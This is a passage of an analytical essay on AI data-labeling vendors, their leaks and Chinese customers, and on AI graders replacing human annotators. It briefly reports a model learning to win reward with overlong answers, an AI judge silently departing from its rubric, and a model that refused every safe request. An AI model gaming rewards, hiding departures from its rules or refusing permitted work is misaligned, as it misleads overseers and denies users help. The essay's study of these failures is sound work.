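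By November, xAI's work had moved into a SpaceX group called Super Intelligence. The group had just laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The cuts suggest that a job inside a lab isn't necessarily more secure than one with a vendor, although they weren't aimed at tutors. Employees who expect to leave soon have as little reason as contractors to learn a guideline thoroughly.

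Meta drafted engineers it already employed to label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that these engineers, in a 6,500-person unit, were in open revolt by June 2026. Meta's technology chief called the reorganization "atrocious". An employer has the right to assign such work, but engineers who feel entitled to a different job may do no more of it than they have to. Hart and Moore's theory of grievances predicts this response, which they call shading. A vendor's annotator who applied for labeling work might well read the ibuprofen answers more carefully than an engineer who resents the task.

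### One vendor, several rivals

茄子 reports that Mercor works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and for newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI. These labs compete on the qualities their guidelines describe. Information could pass from one to another through copied files, a stolen database or the memory of someone who has worked for both.

Memory is the hardest of these to control by contract. Suppose a manager learns on one lab's project that an answer with a wrong dose should always lose, then teaches the same rule on a rival's. The manager hasn't copied a document and may sincerely consider the rule common sense. The first lab would have trouble proving that the rule was its secret, or that the manager hadn't already known it. A confidentiality clause is much more useful against someone who takes the guideline itself.

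Journalists have obtained internal files from OpenAI's contractor projects and from a Scale program for Google, but criminals are a bigger worry. In March 2026, Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, meaning that intruders got in through software or services the company depended on. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄小艺 and 王兆洋, 2026) reports that four terabytes of data leaked and that a class-action lawsuit followed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it as of July.

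A breach at a shared vendor can expose several labs at once, but the vendor bears only part of the loss, so it has reason to spend less on security than its customers would like. Labs can demand security audits or bring the work in-house, but labs have leaks too. In June 2026, Meta paused a program that collected its employees' data for AI training after leaks of private staff chats, which IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) describes.

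Secrecy can also make a guideline less complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give this as one reason contracts have gaps, since a party that knows about a missing case may keep quiet to avoid revealing something valuable. A lab secretly preparing a service for pharmacists might leave pharmacists out of a guideline that a shared vendor will read. The vendor's annotators would then judge the ibuprofen answers as advice for the general public. The lab could safely give its own employees the fuller version, which may be one of the best reasons to keep sensitive projects in-house.

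### American vendors and Chinese labs

The dispute over shared vendors became political in 2026. In November, according to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese labs, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible. The evidence varied by company. ChinaTalk said it had reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold Alibaba simulated software-engineering tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis believed that Surge had sold Moonshot and Z.ai training environments that played a major part in improving two of their models.

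Mercor has published some evidence of how much such material can help. Its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for training a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. After training, the model solved 27 percent of a separate set of 480 tasks at the first attempt, up from 16 percent. Mercor doesn't say that Alibaba bought the tasks.

A vendor can sell to two rivals without passing one's secrets to the other, for example by hiring doctors to write new tasks for each. But ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. The buyer of a reused environment benefits from design choices that an earlier customer may have paid for. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale's blog, Fenkell (2026) says that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it". Scale says it refuses to sell to Chinese labs, so it gains if customers come to distrust competitors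 that sell to them.

Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* describes public criticism of Mercor by the founders of its competitor Scale and another vendor, Micro1. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

Mercor has little money at stake in China so far. About 2 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from there, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), citing the New York Post and Forbes. If that quarter brought in at least half of the $614 million that Mercor earned in the first six months, the Chinese share was $6 million or somewhat more. That looks like a poor reason to risk the trust of American labs, which provide most of the remaining revenue. But Mercor may expect the business to grow. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the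 company plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking more Chinese clients.

American politicians may force the choice. In *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, King (2026) reports that Representative Michael McCaul wants vendors with US government contracts to stop helping companies the Pentagon has linked to China's military. Fenkell says two House committees recommended in November that Congress examine the sales.

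A lab that worries about reuse can buy exclusive rights to particular tasks instead of buying the vendor. Barber and Denain found that exclusive rights to environments cost four to five times the ordinary price. The purchase in effect gives the lab residual control over one asset, but the people who wrote the tasks can still use what they learned on the next project.

### Splitting the work

Labs often use several vendors at once, as Google and Amazon do. A lab with three vendors can drop one after a breach, a takeover or a bankruptcy and still get its labels. It can also negotiate from a stronger position when a vendor demands a high price for changing a guideline mid-contract.

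The drawback is that each relationship becomes easier to abandon, so the prospect of future business is a weaker reason for faithful work. In the earlier example, faithful work on a batch cost the vendor $40,000, and continuing the relationship was worth $90,000 to the lab and vendor together. If the lab splits every batch equally between two vendors, both figures halve to $20,000 and $45,000 for each vendor relationship, which is still enough to sustain faithful work. But the lab can now move work to the other vendor immediately. If this improves its fallback by $3,000 per half-batch, the joint gain from continuing with either vendor falls from $5,000 to $2,000 per half-batch. At a 90 percent chance of another batch, continuing is then worth only $18,000, less than the $20,000 a vendor saves by skimping.

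A lab also has to choose how to divide work between vendors. If it sends medicine to one and coding to another, neither learns everything the lab is trying to improve, but the lab can't compare their labels. If both label some of the same pairs, the lab can see where their readings of the guideline differ, but it must teach the guideline to both companies and trust both with it.

Vendors are diversifying too. Mercor expects foundation model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from about 91 percent in the first half of 2026, and Scale is moving toward applications. A vendor that succeeds will depend less on each lab's next order and may be less likely to collapse when one lab leaves.

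### When outsourcing is the better choice

Competition among vendors is a strong argument for keeping annotation outside the lab. When OpenAI decided that Scale couldn't supply enough expertise, it could turn to Mercor. If OpenAI had owned Scale, it would have had to rebuild the company's workforce or pay for a second source. Competition also lets labs drop vendors that do poor work. 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 report that labs have begun testing whether purchased data improves their models and blacklisting vendors whose data is a mess.

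Demand for labels also rises and falls. Suppose a lab needs 500 annotators for six weeks of the year and 50 for the other 46. Each annotator earns $1,200 a week, and a vendor charges the lab $1,800 a week for each one. This is the same ratio as at Mercor, which passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

| Arrangement | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Employ 500 people all year | $31.2 million |
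| Get everyone through a vendor | $9.5 million |
| Employ 50 and get the other 450 through a vendor for six weeks | $8.0 million |

At these prices, an employee is cheaper than a vendor's annotator only if the lab has work for that person in at least 35 weeks of the year. The true figure is higher, because the lab would also pay for recruitment and management. The 50 permanent employees could also review the vendor's labels and keep the record of how the lab settled unclear cases, so that the lab doesn't have to start again when it changes vendors.

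## Whether rules applied by AI graders close the gaps

A lab can give its written rules to an AI model and have the model grade the answers. The lab then needs fewer annotators and has less reason to worry about a vendor's prices, leaks and other customers. Annotators can protect their hourly earnings by skimming, an incentive the model doesn't have. But the rules are still incomplete, so something has to settle the cases they omit.

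### Turning a guideline into yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who reported the hotline mistake, published a method of this kind in 2024. They broke the instructions a lab would otherwise give annotators for scoring replies to unsafe requests into propositions, statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language." Rules then rank replies by which propositions are true, so that a refusal that scolds the user ranks below a polite one but above a reply that supplies the forbidden material.

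A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The method then adds up two kinds of score:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number from the grader, usually the probability that one proposition is true, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. Software then adjusted the weights until better replies tended to get higher totals. The adjustment took a couple of minutes on a laptop because each type of reply had only about 20 weights.

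Suppose a lab applies the method to the ibuprofen answers with two propositions, "misstates a dose" and "omits a serious warning". The reward model gives the short answer A one point and the longer answer B two. The grader assigns a 90 percent probability to B misstating a dose and to A omitting a warning, and 5 percent to each of the other two possibilities. With weights of −3 for a wrong dose and −1 for a missing warning, A scores −0.05 and B scores −0.75, so A wins. If the lab swaps the weights, A scores −1.75 and B scores 0.95, so B wins even though the grader's probabilities are the same. Whoever sets the weights now decides which fault is worse, a judgment annotators used to make when they chose between answers.

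The researchers labeled only 518 replies by hand and used them to test and reword their questions to the grader. The smallest grader they tried was right 44 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss. Two larger ones were right 68 and 75 percent of the time, and the largest, about the size of GPT-4, reached 94 percent. The largest was right 99 percent of the time on insults but only 83 percent of the time on whether a reply was complete and accurate, the qualities in doubt in the ibuprofen pair.

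### Whether the annotators had equally precise instructions

OpenAI compared a model trained with its method to one trained on annotators' safety labels and one trained only to be helpful. Researchers well versed in the safety policies judged the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
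| With annotators' safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is a kind of average that drops sharply if either percentage is low. The model trained on annotators' safety labels was the safest of the three but lost points for refusing too many harmless requests. It trailed by less in an automated evaluation that used the same kind of grader, 91.1 to 94.4.

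The annotators had detailed rules for scoring a reply, knew the policies, and had labeled similar prompts for months. However, they had no rule about the collection as a whole. They sampled four replies to each prompt and had instructions to make them diverse, but nobody had specified how many safe requests should include a refusal as an example of a bad reply, and only a third did. The first model trained on these labels refused every safe request in the test. The researchers repaired the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50, and the 91.7 comes from the repaired version.

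So every label could have followed the guideline while the model still learned the wrong behavior. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader scores whatever the model writes during training, including any needless refusals. This advantage doesn't show that the grader applies rules better than people do. A direct test would have annotators and the grader score the same replies, then compare both sets of scores with the researchers' judgments.

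Mu and colleagues also assume that the relevant people have already agreed on which requests are unsafe and how the chatbot should respond. Reaching that agreement is much of the work of completing the contract. Their rules do address the hotline problem. A reply to someone considering self-harm gets credit if it lists no resources and is marked down if it gives a US number. But the rule is crude, so a reply with the right number for the user's country would presumably lose the same credit.

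### Broad principles and five judges

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, leaves much more for the AI to decide. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful responds to harmful requests. A copy of the model criticizes each response under a principle drawn at random from a list, and the original model rewrites the response. After several rounds, the lab trains a new model on the rewritten responses. In the second stage, the new model writes pairs of answers. An AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits another randomly drawn principle, and these picks replace annotators' preference labels.

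Under one principle, the judge picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. This is a standard, like "a careful pharmacist", so it leaves the judge discretion. The judge's choice can also depend on which principle it randomly draws, since it might choose answer A under a principle about harm and answer B under one about helpfulness. What the chatbot learns would then depend partly on how many principles of each kind are on the list.

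He and colleagues measured how differently AI models read such principles. They reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution as rules and asked five models whether answers from real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the answers. Their measure of disagreement is entropy:

disagreement = −Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. The result is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

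They tried two remedies, both modeled on American law. The first was to give the AI judges one of twelve interpretive instructions, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, judges with no such instruction disagreed the most or nearly the most, but which instruction helped depended on the rule. Narrow and broad readings can lead to opposite verdicts, so the lab has to know which it wants before it can use this remedy.

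The second remedy was to have an AI model rewrite the rule and to keep the version that caused the least disagreement among the judges. This time the judges were twelve copies of a single model, each given a different instruction for interpreting the rule.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
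| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Disagreement over three other revised rules also fell below 0.1. The first revision probably works by requiring less. Judges could disagree about whether a cake recipe broke the old rule, since it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly doesn't promote torture. If the lab wanted its chatbot to speak out against cruelty, the revised rule no longer requires that. The second revision is hardly clearer to a human reader, yet the disagreement nearly vanished, which suggests that the twelve copies had found a wording they all happened to interpret the same way. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. The researchers acknowledge that consistent judgments may still not match what a rule's author intended.

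### Rules that conflict, and rules in a crowd

OpenAI's published model specification is much more detailed than a list of principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for its weak points using more than 300,000 invented requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve computing costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and an AI model scored how strongly each response favored each value. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

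The researchers then had three AI evaluators check responses from five OpenAI models against the specification. By majority vote, all five responses were in violation or unclear for 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests and 5.1 percent of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. A finer breakdown put the share at 0.7 percent where the models disagreed least and 9.7 percent where they disagreed most. The finding that such violations are 5 to 13 times as common under strong disagreement is based on these comparisons, and it covers only cases where every model fails. When five quite different responses all fail, the cause is more likely to be the rules than the models. For example, the specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information, so both helping with some research questions and refusing them can break a rule.

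The exact percentages depend on the evaluators, who agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42). If one evaluator's objection had been enough, the 9.7 percent figure would have risen to 49.4 percent. In one case, a chatbot explained in general terms how banks assess loans. One evaluator accepted this as educational, but another wanted a disclaimer that the chatbot wasn't a licensed adviser. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to different readings of the specification rather than oversights.

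Even a single AI grader can reach different verdicts on the same rule, depending on whether it sees that rule alone or with others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification, presented both one at a time and all together. In a test conversation about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the chatbot's reply broke the rule on regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57. The two methods gave conflicting verdicts on roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations when graded on two rules, and on 40 to 80 percent when graded on all 57.

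Chance would explain part of that increase. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2 percent of the time, checking 57 rules separately will produce at least one false alarm in about 68 percent of conversations. But random errors wouldn't explain why the judges were nearly always more lenient about a rule when they were given it along with the others. Liao and colleagues worry that this leniency could weaken rules a lab regards as absolute.

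Training one judge to be consistent cut its rate of conflicting verdicts from 71 to 38 percent. Adding explicit priorities and exemptions to the rules also helped. But a ranking alone may not be enough. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions, which often made its choices in specific dilemmas fit the ranking less well.

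### What labs still buy from people

Labs still pay people to decide what the grader should look for. Much of this work now goes into rubrics, which often apply to a single prompt. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a model on about 320 prompts from a set in which experts had chosen an average of seven criteria per prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had AI models write the rubrics to avoid the cost of human annotation, but gave them reference answers to work from. Each rubric item had a label such as "essential", "important" or "pitfall". A rubric for the ibuprofen question might label the right dose essential and the kidney warning important, and so settle which of the two answers is better. But it would cover only that prompt, so the lab would have to pay for another rubric for paracetamol.

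The same gaps appear at this smaller scale. An evaluator can't apply a criterion that its rubric doesn't contain, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, reports that rubrics often leave things out, mix separate qualities or reward in the wrong direction. Vague degrees also cause problems. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) says that AI judges and experts agreed less about criteria that were "partially satisfied". The research agent's developers counted partly meeting a positive criterion as failing it, so a passing mention of kidneys might earn nothing.

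The choice of grader also affects the result when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with the same medical rubrics under five AI judges. Its score on a test of health answers rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Under one judge, 97 percent of its answers ran to the length limit, compared with 4 percent before training. Under another, 43 percent did, until the researchers added a length penalty that cut the share to 0.2 percent without lowering the score. The penalty was in effect a clause missing from the original guidelines, and the need for it became clear only after the model had learned to gain reward with overlong answers.

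Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* divides training environments into copied apps, tasks with their rubrics or tests, and worlds, which hold the messages and files of a realistic project. Copying websites is slow, routine engineering, which is why labs outsource much of it, according to Kourabi and Patel. Any part of an environment, not just the rubric, can leave something out. Suppose an agent has to schedule a meeting and picks an hour when one participant will be at a funeral. If the builders put no message about the funeral in the simulated inbox, the agent can't learn to avoid the clash. If they included the message but no test checks for the clash, the agent still gets full marks.

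Real projects contain details that nobody would think to invent, and vendors have begun looking for them. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor sought a startup founder or technology chief who could authorize access to a "substantial, production codebase". Such a codebase would record many engineering decisions that no rubric lists, though it wouldn't show which of them were good.

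### Cheap, quick and wrong in the same places

AI grading is much cheaper than human labeling. The judging in *Autorubric*'s training run cost about $12 for 12,800 answers, or a tenth of a cent each. At that price, regrading the 20,000 pairs in the earlier example of an amended guideline would cost about $40, compared with $200,000 for relabeling at $10 a pair. Revision is also quicker. Mu and colleagues audited annotators' labels weekly to find gaps in the instructions, whereas a reworded question to a grader applies to all the data at once. When they added rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, the resulting chatbot's refusal rate on safe requests fell by about 10 percentage points. Somebody still has to check that the grader applies each new wording as intended, but a few hundred labeled examples may be enough.

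A lab that uses one AI grader gets one reading of the guideline, whereas two vendors might interpret it differently. This makes the labels more uniform, but a misreading affects all of them.

Adding AI graders from other companies has limited benefit because they often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a specialized classifier, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, while independent errors would have matched about half the time. On graded scales, the AI graders agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

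Some of these shared errors may be correct applications of incomplete guidelines. Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven sets with graded scales, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that people may have been following rating conventions that nobody wrote down. Human annotators share mistakes too, as the hotline replies suggest, but their mistakes may be different from the graders'. Having people check a sample of the pairs on which the graders agree would therefore be a sensible use of a small annotation budget.

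People can also object to a bad rule. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how researchers who sort interview passages into themes set the awkward ones aside, argue about them and revise the categories. A language model that sorts the passages first can displace this discussion and revision by giving every passage a label. Many annotators who work for vendors have less chance to object than these researchers do, because they have no time to raise a question or nobody to ask.

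AI graders can depart from rules without telling anyone. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes a rubric that required output in Chinese. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, accepted English because the user had written in English. A thoughtful annotator might have asked whether the rubric was a mistake, but the judge's recorded grade would not show that it had departed from the rubric.

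A lab can let AI graders express doubt by changing the permitted answers. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in abstract comparisons between values, every model chose one of those answers at least 48 percent of the time. Graders with the same option might flag many unclear cases for the lab's researchers, and those cases would have no labels until somebody settled them.
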